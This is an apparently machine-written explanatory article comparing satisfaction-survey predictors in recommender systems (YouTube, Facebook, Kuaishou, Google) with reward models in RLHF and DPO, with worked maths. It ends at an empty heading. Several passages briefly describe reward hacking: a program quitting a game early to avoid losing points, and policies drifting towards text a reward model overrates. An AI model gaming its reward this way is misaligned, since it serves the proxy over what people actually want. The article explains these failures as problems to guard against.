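# Satisfaction surveys in recommender systems and reward models in language-model training

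## Learning from what people say they like

Satisfaction surveys and reward models are both ways to train software on people's stated opinions. In a satisfaction survey, users of a product such as YouTube or Facebook judge a video or post they have just seen by answering a short question inside the product. A reward model is a program that scores the output of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers train it on ratings from people who have read such output. In both cases, developers can question only a small number of people, so they train a model to predict the answers they did not collect, then adjust the product to score well on those predictions.

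### What people do and what they want

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. On YouTube, it fills the homepage and the "Up Next" panel. YouTube said in 2021 that its recommendations led to more viewing than channel subscriptions or search. The system must estimate what each user will value, and the most plentiful evidence is behaviour. An engagement signal is a record of what a user did with an item, such as a click, a like, a share or the time spent watching. The system uses past signals to predict future ones. Meta, the owner of Facebook, describes its feed ranking as a series of such predictions, including how likely a user is to comment on a post.

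Platforms have good reason to work this way. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They cite 2020 experiments in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed ordered largely by time of posting. Over the next three months, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Staff from several of the platforms reported that in their own long-running tests, users given such a feed were also less likely to come back, which the industry calls lower retention.

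Time spent is still only a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for satisfaction. YouTube has had to revise its proxy more than once. A click counts in a video's favour even if the title is misleading, as when a video that promises Wimbledon highlights shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The company therefore added watch time to its signals in 2012. Views immediately dropped by 20%, but the company kept the change because it believed viewers were getting more value. Watch time was also an imperfect proxy. Cristos Goodrow, who wrote the account, recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

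*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on YouTube's short-video feed, describes three people who watch the same long video to the end. One scrolls on, one presses "like" and one presses "dislike", but all three count equally as completed views. Measuring viewing in other units doesn't help much, because minutes watched depend heavily on a video's length, while the share of the video watched favours short ones.

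Two studies of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, differ on how closely viewing behaviour matches opinion. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, examined a month of viewing by 7,601 users who had pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" at least once. The share of a video that these users watched had the same distribution for the videos they flagged as for the rest. This is only limited evidence that watch time is a poor sign of dislike, because the flagged videos are probably a small and unusual part of what people disliked. The buttons take several taps to reach, and over 95% of these users flagged at most one video in a hundred. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, asked viewers directly and found a link. Users' engagement was well below their own average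 for videos they called unsatisfying and well above it for videos they called satisfying.

Engagement is therefore some evidence of satisfaction, but a platform that relies on it will often be wrong. In January 2026, Meta reported that its earlier rules for inferring users' interests on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, had a precision of 48.3%. When the rules marked a video as matching someone's interests, survey answers confirmed the match slightly less than half the time.

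Some of the error takes the form of regret. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues captured the phone screens of 17 people every five seconds for a week and had them mark, each evening, the sessions they regretted. On social media, the participants most regretted viewing algorithmically recommended content and comments, though the sample is too small to support a general estimate. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that how far a session ran past the user's intended time predicted regret about twice as strongly as the session's length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). Logs might therefore miss some of this regret, because a platform can record how long a session lasted but seldom has a record of how long the user meant it to last.

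Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a theoretical model to explain how this can happen even on a platform run solely to make users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest who ate them was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. Sessions can therefore grow longer because the content has become more worthwhile or because the impulsive side is making more of the decisions, and the model shows that more behavioural data of the same kind would not tell the platform which is happening. The model does not treat all engaging content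 as harmful, and it does not measure how often impulse is the reason sessions grow longer.

### Asking directly

A platform can get around part of this problem by asking users directly. Since 2019 Facebook has asked some users, "Is this post worth your time?" Gupta (2021) explains in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* that people mostly answer outside the moment of reacting to a post, so their answers give a fuller picture than likes and comments do. Kuaishou asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the options "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" and "Uncertain". The question appears at the bottom of the screen only after the user has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so that the answer is based on some viewing. YouTube asks users to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

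Surveys have a further advantage in how they reach people. A minority of users produces most of the clicks and likes on a typical platform, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, whereas the platform can show a survey to a random sample. (Who then chooses to answer is a separate problem.)

A survey answer is also a proxy, though a closer one. It depends on the question's wording. Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to questions such as "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A survey answer can also leave out things the platform cares about. Someone may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend that video whatever its rating, so it lets other considerations overrule the survey.

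### Why language models needed ratings

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in any stretch of text. It writes by adding one likely word after another. OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained its model GPT-3 to do this on a large dataset of text. GPT-3 could summarize, translate and answer questions, but it could also completely misinterpret a request. Fortune (2022) gave the example of a user who types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" and gets back a run of similar phrases. This is useless as an answer, though it is a reasonable continuation of the text, since one request often follows another in a worksheet or a list of essay topics. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI (research on making AI systems do what people intend), said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the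 next word is very different from safely doing the task the user has in mind.

A large collection of text records what people wrote, just as a watch log records what people watched. Nobody compiled either to show whether a particular answer or video served the person who received it.

In traditional reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward that its designer has specified. Developers could in principle train a language model this way by writing a formula for a good answer, but success is hard to define for most tasks that matter, and a flawed definition can reward the wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions a program that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the designer's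 formula with people's judgements of what the system does.

OpenAI applied this to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company asked people, known as labellers, to compare outputs and then used their preferences as the reward in further training. OpenAI's labellers judged that the resulting InstructGPT models gave more appropriate answers and followed explicit instructions more reliably. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that these had become the default models for its customers.

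### Ask, predict, optimize

Stripped of detail, the survey-trained recommender and the chatbot rest on the same scheme:

1. Ask a few people what they think of particular items or outputs.
2. Train a model on their answers, so that it can predict the answer in all the cases where nobody asked.
3. Adjust the system so that it produces more of what the model predicts people will approve of.

The system that developers adjust in this way is called the policy. A recommender's policy picks items, and a chatbot's policy writes text. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Xu, Badam and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender built at Google with all of these parts. It used survey answers as a proxy for satisfaction. One neural network predicted the missing answers for everything users had consumed, and a second, the policy, learned to choose items using those predictions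 as part of its reward.

Suppose several hundred people watch a video on how to mend a bicycle brake, and a handful of them are asked to rate it. One gives it five stars, and another, who owns a different kind of brake, gives it two. The platform uses these ratings, along with those for many other videos, to train a survey predictor, a model that estimates how a given user would answer the survey about a given item. The predictor estimates that a man who hasn't seen the video, but tends to finish and like repair tutorials, would probably rate it highly, so theAI platform moves it up his list. The estimate is lower for a woman who mostly watches cycling races, so the video moves down hers. Neither of them has answered a survey, and the platform may never find out if an estimate is wrong.

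During a chatbot's training, a labeller reads two candidate replies to the request about the moon landing. One explains in short sentences that astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket and walked on it. The other lists more requests of the same kind. She prefers the explanation. The reward model learns from her choice and many others, and can then score replies that no person has read, including replies to questions that no labeller has seen. The language model writes many practice replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. When a parent later types in the request, the chatbot explains the landing.

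The two paths differ in some respects. The viewer rated the video for herself, while the labeller judged a reply that someone else would receive. The recommender chose among existing videos, but the language model can compose any text, including text unlike anything the labellers rated. A platform usually uses its predictor as one of several inputs when it ranks videos, while a chatbot's developers use the reward model mainly during training.

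In both systems the predictor is a separate component, so developers can test it on its own. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them, and Kaufmann and colleagues list this kind of testing among the benefits of a separate reward model. Such a test measures how well the model predicts answers, but it cannot establish that the answers were a good guide to what people wanted.

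### Analogy and precursor

People who link satisfaction surveys to RLHF may be making either of two claims, and the evidence for one does little for the other.

According to the analogy, the two systems fail in the same ways because they have the same structure. Platforms have had trouble with too few survey answers, unrepresentative respondents and predicted ratings that stop tracking real satisfaction. If the analogy is right, language models should have the same problems for the same reasons. A similar structure is not enough to establish this, because the differences just described might remove a failure that is common on platforms or make a mild one severe.

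The claim that platforms' satisfaction surveys were a precursor of RLHF can mean that the platforms came first or, more strongly, that the developers of RLHF took the idea from them. The stronger claim would need evidence such as citations, shared staff or the developers' own testimony, because engineers facing similar problems can easily arrive at similar designs without contact. Even the weaker claim depends on what counts as a precursor. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) reports that the company was using survey answers to lower some viral posts in its feed by December 2015, more than six years before InstructGPT. But it describes acting on what a majority said about a particular post, without a clear step of predicting each user's answer. InstructGPT also had predecessors, and Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to work of 2011 on learning from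 preferences. In at least one case, influence has run in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues, writing about Kuaishou's survey in 2026, say that advances in aligning large language models inspired their method.

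## How a survey predictor and a reward model are trained and used

A survey predictor and a reward model each take two inputs and return one number. The first input, x, is the situation in which the system has to act. For a video platform, x is a user with their viewing history and details such as the time of day. For a chatbot, it is the prompt, the text the chatbot must respond to. The second input, y, is something the system could offer, either an item from the catalogue or a written reply. The policy, written π(y | x), is the probability that the system offers y in situation x. The two kinds of training share much of their mathematics in this notation, which makes their differences easier to see.

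### Predicting a survey answer

A survey predictor is trained on survey answers, each attached to one user and one item. Platforms often ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and then group the ratings into two categories. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, the paper on Google's recommender, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as satisfied and anything lower as dissatisfied, based on user studies. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking how well a video matches the viewer's interests and reducing the five grades to two, to simplify the modelling and remove some of the noise in people's answers.

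Let c be 1 for a satisfied answer and 0 for a dissatisfied one. The predictor computes a score s(x, y), which can be any number, and the sigmoid function σ turns the score into a probability p:

p = σ(s(x, y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters to reduce the logistic loss, averaged over all the answers:

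loss = −(c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p))

The loss for each survey answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to that answer. If it predicted a 0.8 chance of satisfaction, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, when the user is satisfied and −log 0.2, or 1.61, when the user is dissatisfied. Because confident mistakes produce a large loss, the predictor's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often users in the same situation are satisfied.

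A developer could instead train the predictor to estimate the rating itself, using a squared-error loss. Christakopoulou and colleagues tried both in live experiments, and predicting satisfied or dissatisfied worked better. They suspect this is because their measure of success came from a model trained in a similar way, so the result may not carry over to a platform that measures satisfaction differently. Reducing the scale to two labels also loses information, since a 4 and a 5 get the same label, as do a 1 and a 3.

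Most of the answers in Christakopoulou and colleagues' data were favourable, and a predictor can look accurate on such data by predicting satisfaction every time. They therefore gave dissatisfied answers extra weight in the loss. Weights of three or five worked best at separating satisfied from dissatisfied answers in data the predictor had not seen. The extra weight makes the predictor overestimate dissatisfaction, so they then adjusted its outputs to match the real proportions. Without that adjustment, the predictor might still rank videos sensibly, but an output of 0.8 would no longer mean an 80% chance of a satisfied answer.

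The predictor's accuracy also depends on its inputs. Christakopoulou and colleagues compared a version that received only the user's history and context with one that received only the item, its creator and the time the user had spent on it. The two predicted unseen answers equally well, and a version with both sets of inputs did better than either. The user's history and context may help partly because some people give higher ratings than others.

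Meta's ranking system already makes many predictions about each video, and its survey predictor is a small additional layer that takes those predictions as inputs. The survey predictor classified 71.5% of cases correctly, compared with 59.5% for the earlier rules.

To use the predictor, a platform calculates p for each candidate item and then ranks the candidates. If three repair videos get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for a viewer, a platform that relied on the predictor alone would show them in that order. Meta feeds the probability into a larger ranking formula and also uses the predictor earlier, when the system gathers candidates.

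### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models more often ask people to compare replies. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They first wrote good replies to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then wrote several replies to each prompt in another set, and the labellers ranked them. Each ranking covered four to nine replies, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A ranking implies a comparison for every pair of replies, so four replies yield six comparisons and nine yield 36.

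The reward model has to turn these comparisons into a score r(x, y) for each single reply. To connect scores with choices, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of how people choose between two options. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it in the following form, where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two replies to the same prompt:

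P(first reply preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Suppose the reward model scores a clear explanation of the moon landing at 1.2 and a muddled one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller would choose the clear explanation 69% of the time.

Training compares such predictions with the labellers' actual choices. If r⁺ is the score of the reply that the labeller preferred and r⁻ the score of the reply that she rejected, the loss is:

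loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

If the labeller chose the clear explanation, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If she chose the muddled one, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training will narrow or reverse the gap between the scores. The reward model uses the same logistic loss as the survey predictor, but applies it to the difference between two scores instead of a single score.

If labellers choose the clear explanation 69 times in 100, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is 0.8, and a wider gap raises the loss. A small gap can therefore mean either that two replies are about equally good or that people disagree strongly about them, and the scores don't show which.

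OpenAI built its reward model from the language model that had learned to imitate the labellers' replies. It removed the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, and trained the network to output a single number. The reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 175 billion in the largest InstructGPT model. The smaller size saved computing power, and OpenAI had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

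In a ranking of nine replies, each reply takes part in eight comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it matched its training data too closely and predicted new choices less well. OpenAI solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, so the network also had to score each reply only once.

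In one test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers who had supplied their training data. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so part of the models' error reflects disagreement among the labellers.

### What ratings and comparisons leave out

Ratings and comparisons carry different information, because a comparison has no zero point. If both scores in the moon-landing example fell by five, to −3.8 and −4.6, the difference would still be 0.8 and the predicted choice would still be 69%. The reward model could not learn which pair of scores is right from any number of comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount can be different for every prompt, so comparisons alone also can't show whether a reply to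 one prompt is better than a reply to another.

As a result, a labeller who only compares replies cannot report that both are bad. If one reply to the request about the moon landing gives the wrong year and the other gives the wrong country, she can still rank them, and her answer looks the same as a choice between two excellent replies. Kaufmann and colleagues describe studies that also let people call two options equal, which researchers usually treat as an even chance of preferring either, or incomparable, which removes the pair from the data. Neither answer records that both options were poor.

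A survey records the level of a viewer's satisfaction, since she can give one star to every video she watches. A platform can therefore use the predicted level of satisfaction as well as the order of the items. When Christakopoulou and colleagues trained their recommender, an item earned no reward if its predicted probability of satisfaction was below a cut-off of 0.75, however long the user had spent on it. A developer could not set such a cut-off for a reward model from comparisons alone.

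Comparisons nevertheless have a large advantage in consistency. A rating depends on the rater's own standard, so a strict person's 3 may express the same opinion as a generous person's 4. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people who rate a single example have nothing to anchor their judgement, which makes it hard to stay consistent, and that people generally find comparisons easier to give. Strictness also does less damage to comparisons because the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. If a generous labeller adds half a point to both scores, the difference stays the same, so the subtraction removes this kind of bias along with the zero point.

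Comparisons can also separate two options that would get the same rating. Two replies may both deserve five stars, but a labeller who sees them side by side can often say which is better. This is useful for training a language model once most of its replies are acceptable.

However, each comparison contains little information. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on pairs can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good replies, rather than what made people like them. Ranking several replies provides more information but takes the labeller more effort. Some researchers have also let people indicate how strongly they prefer one option, which recovers some of the information a plain choice leaves out. A survey rating also contains little information once a platform has reduced it to satisfied or dissatisfied.

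Developers can combine ratings and comparisons. Besides ranking replies, OpenAI's labellers rated each reply's overall quality from 1 to 7 and noted specific faults, such as harmful advice or invented facts. OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model and the ratings to evaluate its models. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues turned separate survey answers into comparisons. They paired videos that had better answers with videos that had worse ones, and trained on the difference between the two scores, using the same loss as reward models. They chose this method because ranking depends more on the order of the videos than on their absolute scores. A set of comparisons cannot be turned back into ratings.

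### Training a language model against the scores

After training a reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the language model's parameters so that its replies to customers' prompts would score higher. Each prompt and reply was treated as a complete episode, so the reward did not depend on how a conversation might continue.

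The aim of this training, the RLHF objective, has two parts. The policy should earn a high average reward, and it should stay close to a reference model π₀, normally the model with which the reinforcement learning started:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is calculated by averaging log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the replies that the policy writes. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model. If the policy has become twice as likely as the reference model to write a certain reply, the penalty for that reply is 0.69β. If it has become ten times as likely, the penalty is 2.3β.

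Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for text similar to the replies that people judged, and the penalty discourages the policy from leaving that range. Second, the penalty preserves variety, because without it the policy could settle on a single high-scoring reply. The scores' lack of a fixed zero point does not affect this stage, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt would not change which policy is best. A zero point matters only if someone reads a score on its own, for instance to decide whether a reply is good enough to send. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the replies written by labellers averaged zero, but this was a convention that did not come from the comparisons.

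The best balance between reward and penalty has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The policy's probability for each reply is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to one.

A case with only two possible replies shows what β does. Suppose their scores are again 1.2 and 0.4, and the reference model writes each reply 50% of the time. The best policy then writes the better reply 69% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.2. If the reference model instead wrote the better reply only 10% of the time, those figures would fall to about 20% and 86%. Lowering β therefore gives the reward model's scores more influence relative to the reference model's probabilities, whether or not the scores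 are right.

OpenAI found that this training made its models worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. It reduced the damage by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text. Labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the full-sized GPT-3. These comparisons show that people in the labellers' position liked the new replies better, which is also what OpenAI had trained the models to achieve.

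The recommender that Christakopoulou and colleagues built was also trained by reinforcement learning, using gradients to repeatedly change its parameters in the direction that increased reward. The reward for each item was a measure of engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction. Training also counted rewards from later items in the user's history, with less weight on more distant ones, so it took more of the future into account than InstructGPT's training did. Unlike InstructGPT, the recommender picked items from a catalogue, and its training rule had no KL penalty. A separate ranking model made the final choice among the items it nominated.

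### Training on preferences without a separate reward model

RLHF is cumbersome because developers have to train a reward model and then generate new text throughout the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the assumptions above, developers can skip both steps. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works backwards from the exact solution for the best policy.

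The solution expresses the policy in terms of the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This formula is of little use by itself, because Z(x) is a sum over every reply that the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels:

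r⁺ − r⁻ = β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

Here y⁺ is the reply the labeller preferred and y⁻ is the one she rejected. The last step is to substitute this difference into the reward model's loss, −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻). The loss now contains only probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to replies in the data, so developers can train the policy on it directly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty remains implicit in the use of the reference model.

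The two-reply example confirms the algebra. With β at 1, the best policy raised the probability of the better reply from 50% to 69% and lowered that of the other from 50% to 31%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 0.32 and −0.48. They differ by 0.8, which is the gap between the original scores. The calculation recovers this gap but not the scores of 1.2 and 0.4, because DPO, like the comparisons it relies on, doesn't set a zero point for the scores.

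During training, DPO makes preferred replies more probable and rejected replies less so, with the largest changes for pairs that the language model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate. In their experiments, DPO matched or improved on PPO-based RLHF in summarization and in replies to single prompts. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so these experiments did not show whether the same would hold for much larger ones.

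The equivalence also has limits in practice. In RLHF the reward model can score new replies as the policy changes, while standard DPO learns only from the pairs in a fixed dataset. Developers who use DPO also have no separate reward model to test. DPO still depends on people's judgements as much as RLHF does, because it needs the same preference labels.

Kuaishou has adapted DPO for ranking videos. Li and colleagues trained one part of their system on survey answers, and used its output in place of the reference model when they trained the main ranking model. The reference model in ordinary DPO is frozen and represents the model's behaviour before training, whereas Kuaishou's represents satisfaction and keeps changing as new answers arrive. The derivation above assumes a fixed reference model, so it does not guarantee that Kuaishou's version finds the best policy for any particular reward.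 The support for this version comes from the company's tests, in which performance fell when the engineers removed this part of the loss.

### Rewards that do not come from human raters

InstructGPT's recipe is now one of several. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), an overview, describes DPO as a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to use. Many developers of these models can therefore train them on human preferences without building a separate reward model.

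A language model can also supply preferences in place of human raters by comparing replies according to written instructions. In a related method called Constitutional AI, the model criticizes and revises its own replies using a list of principles, and these critiques become training data. The overview notes that this reduces human labelling but makes the final model's behaviour depend on the quality of the principles. People still decide what counts as good, but by writing rules in advance rather than reacting to each reply.

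For some tasks, a program can determine the reward without anyone's opinion, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running code to see if it passes its tests. This does not work for an essay or for advice on a difficult conversation, where there is no answer to check. For such tasks, researchers have been trying rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a grader uses to mark each reply. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) is part of this research and cites five other works on rubrics from the same year.

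Such research shows that alternatives exist and that interest in them is strong, but not how much any leading model's training in 2025 or 2026 still relied on human preferences. A developer can train one model with a learned reward for tone and helpfulness, a program that checks mathematical answers, and an AI grader for safety. The comparison with satisfaction surveys applies most directly to training on human ratings or comparisons, whether through a reward model or DPO. It applies less directly to AI graders, and hardly at all to programs that check answers.

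### Where the two systems differ

A reward model trained on human judgements uses the same mathematics as a survey predictor, but the two differ in who is judging and how the result is used. A survey predictor estimates one user's answer. InstructGPT's reward model was given no information about the person judging a reply, so it gave each reply a single score that pooled the opinions of all the labellers.

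Survey respondents report their own experience, whereas OpenAI's labellers usually had to work out what a customer wanted. OpenAI told the labellers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and acknowledged that they could interpret a prompt differently from how the customer meant it.

The systems also differ in how far a scoring error can change their output. A platform with a flawed predictor may put the wrong video at the top of the list, but sorting cannot create a new video that the predictor would overrate. Gradient training can move a language model towards text that no labeller has ever seen, and the KL penalty is meant to limit this.

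The table shows the usual form of each system. The recommender built by Christakopoulou and colleagues differs in using gradient training, and Kuaishou's differs in using paired answers.

| | Survey predictor | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A user and an item | A prompt and a reply |
| Human answer | A rating from 1 to 5, often cut to satisfied or dissatisfied | A choice between replies to the same prompt, or a ranking of them |
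| Training loss | Logistic loss on one score | Logistic loss on the difference between two scores |
| Output | The probability that this user would be satisfied | A score with no natural zero point |
| Whose judgement | Personal: an estimate for one user | Pooled: one score for everyone |
| What the person judges | An item that they have just seen for themselves | A reply, usually to someone else's prompt |
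| What the policy can offer | Items in an existing catalogue | Any text that the model can write |
| How the prediction takes effect | One-step selection each time the system ranks items | Gradient updates to the language model during training |
| Main limit on the policy | The contents of the catalogue | The KL penalty |

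## Learning from very few answers

Survey answers are rare compared with the other data a platform records. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows its satisfaction survey on about 0.5% of video views and that viewers click on fewer than 2% of the surveys. The company therefore gets at most about one answer for every 10,000 views, and some of those answers may be "Uncertain". At that rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day answers about once every 100 days.

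Christakopoulou and colleagues report similarly few answers on a large, unnamed Google platform. People answered about 2% of the surveys there, and only one engagement signal in thousands came with an answer. Surveys interrupt people who came to watch or read something, so a platform cannot solve the problem just by asking more often. Even if Kuaishou showed ten times as many surveys and people kept answering at the same rate, 999 views in 1,000 would still have no answer.

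Survey answers can number in the millions and still be scarce, because there are so many combinations of users and items to cover. Christakopoulou and colleagues analysed more than two million answers, which would have taken about 100 million surveys at a 2% response rate. *SAQRec* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used a week of data from 9,756 short-video users who had answered surveys. These users gave 62,026 answers, about 1% of their 6.48 million interactions. This share is far higher than Kuaishou's overall rate because the dataset leaves out everyone who never answered. The data included 381,150 videos, which makes about 3.7 billion possible pairs of user and video, with one answer for every 60,000 pairs. At least 83% of the videos had no answer from anyone in the dataset.

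### Why the answers get lost

The simplest way to use survey answers is to add them to the recommender's reward for the views that have them. Christakopoulou and colleagues judged that this would have little effect. Training averages over many recorded views, and if one view in 10,000 has an answer, engagement alone determines the reward for the other 9,999. A developer could compensate by giving each answer 10,000 times the weight, but then one careless answer would count as much as 10,000 views.

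Behaviour cannot simply replace the missing answers. In Google's two million survey answers, people had typically got further through the items they rated highly. But completion varied widely within each rating, and items that people had completed to the same extent received quite different ratings. Completion is therefore a clue to satisfaction, and a model can make a better guess by combining it with other clues.

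### Google's imputation network

Christakopoulou and colleagues call the part of Google's recommender that predicts missing survey answers an imputation network, after the statistical term for filling gaps in data with predictions.

The recommender has a large shared part and two smaller branches, called heads. The shared part includes a recurrent neural network, which processes the user's history one step at a time. It combines this history with details such as the time of day and the type of device to produce a list of numbers that summarizes the user's current state. Each item also has a list of numbers, called an embedding, and items that appeal to similar users tend to have similar embeddings. The policy head uses the two lists to choose items, and the imputation head uses them to estimate the probability that the user would be satisfied.

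In this design, the shared part learns from engagement records, which outnumber survey answers by thousands to one. The survey answers only have to train the imputation head. If the embeddings already place two videos about bicycle brakes close together, an answer about one also improves the prediction for the other. Researchers call this transfer learning, because the model reuses what it learned in a task with a lot of data for a task with little.

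In most networks of this kind, errors from both heads adjust the shared part. Google blocked the adjustments from the imputation head, which is called stopping the gradient, so that a small amount of noisy survey data could not disturb the policy. This may also limit what the imputation head can learn from the surveys. If a thoughtful documentary and a misleading one hold the attention of the same people for the same time, engagement data could give them nearly identical embeddings. The imputation head would then have trouble telling them apart, even if people rated them very differently.

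The policy still depends on the imputation head through its reward, so the engineers first trained the policy on engagement alone and added predicted satisfaction only once the imputation head had become reasonably accurate. They also found that giving too much extra weight to dissatisfied answers worsened the satisfaction predictions and reduced the policy head's accuracy.

The reward was engagement multiplied by predicted satisfaction, but it was set to zero for any item with a predicted satisfaction below 0.75. Suppose a user spends 10 minutes on a repair tutorial with a predicted satisfaction of 0.9 and 15 minutes on a compilation of pranks with a prediction of 0.7. Without the cut-off, the reward is 9 for the tutorial and 10.5 for the pranks, so the recommender still learns to favour the pranks. With the cut-off, the reward for the pranks is zero. In live tests, multiplication alone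 reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement, and the version with the cut-off performed considerably better.

A cut-off also makes the reward sensitive to small errors. An item with a prediction of 0.76 keeps about three quarters of its engagement reward, while one with 0.74 loses all of it.

### What the Google experiment found

Google's recommender is one of several programs on the platform that nominate candidates for a separate ranking model. Christakopoulou and colleagues evaluated the new reward in A/B tests, which randomly assigned users either to a recommender with the new reward or to the same kind of recommender with a reward for engagement alone. The tests lasted more than a month, and the recommender kept training on new interactions, usually less than a day old.

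| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement (uses predicted satisfaction) | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement (uses predicted satisfaction) | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two rows show the main result, which depends on another model's predictions. There were too few survey answers to both train the recommender and measure the experiment, so Google used a second model to predict how each user would have rated each item, and combined its predictions with measured engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues call the predicted ratings "ground truth", although they are estimates.

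The second model had a different structure and considerably different inputs from the imputation network, so the evaluation did not rely on the recommender's own predictions. However, both models predict survey answers and could make the same mistake. If people who dislike a certain kind of video rarely answer surveys, both models might overrate it, and showing more of it would then count as an improvement.

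The other five rows measure what people answered or did, and all five moved in the desired direction. Likes, dislikes and dismissals are an especially useful check because the imputation network used none of them as inputs or labels. Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the changes in these three as significant but give no significance test for the star ratings. The effects are small, as expected when one of several nominating programs changed and the final ranking step did not.

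Li and colleagues rebuilt Google's imputation method, which fills in missing survey answers, on Kuaishou's ranking system and compared it with a simpler version that used survey answers as training labels without filling in the missing ones. Imputation did better on all six measures of ranking accuracy in one part of the app, but in another it did better on three and worse on three. This suggests that imputation's advantage over simpler uses of the answers depends on the data. Kuaishou's own method, which gives survey answers a separate set of parameters, beat imputation on 11 of the 12 measures, though Li and colleagues developed that method and may have tuned it more carefully than their copy of Google's.

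### Reusing the predictions of a larger model

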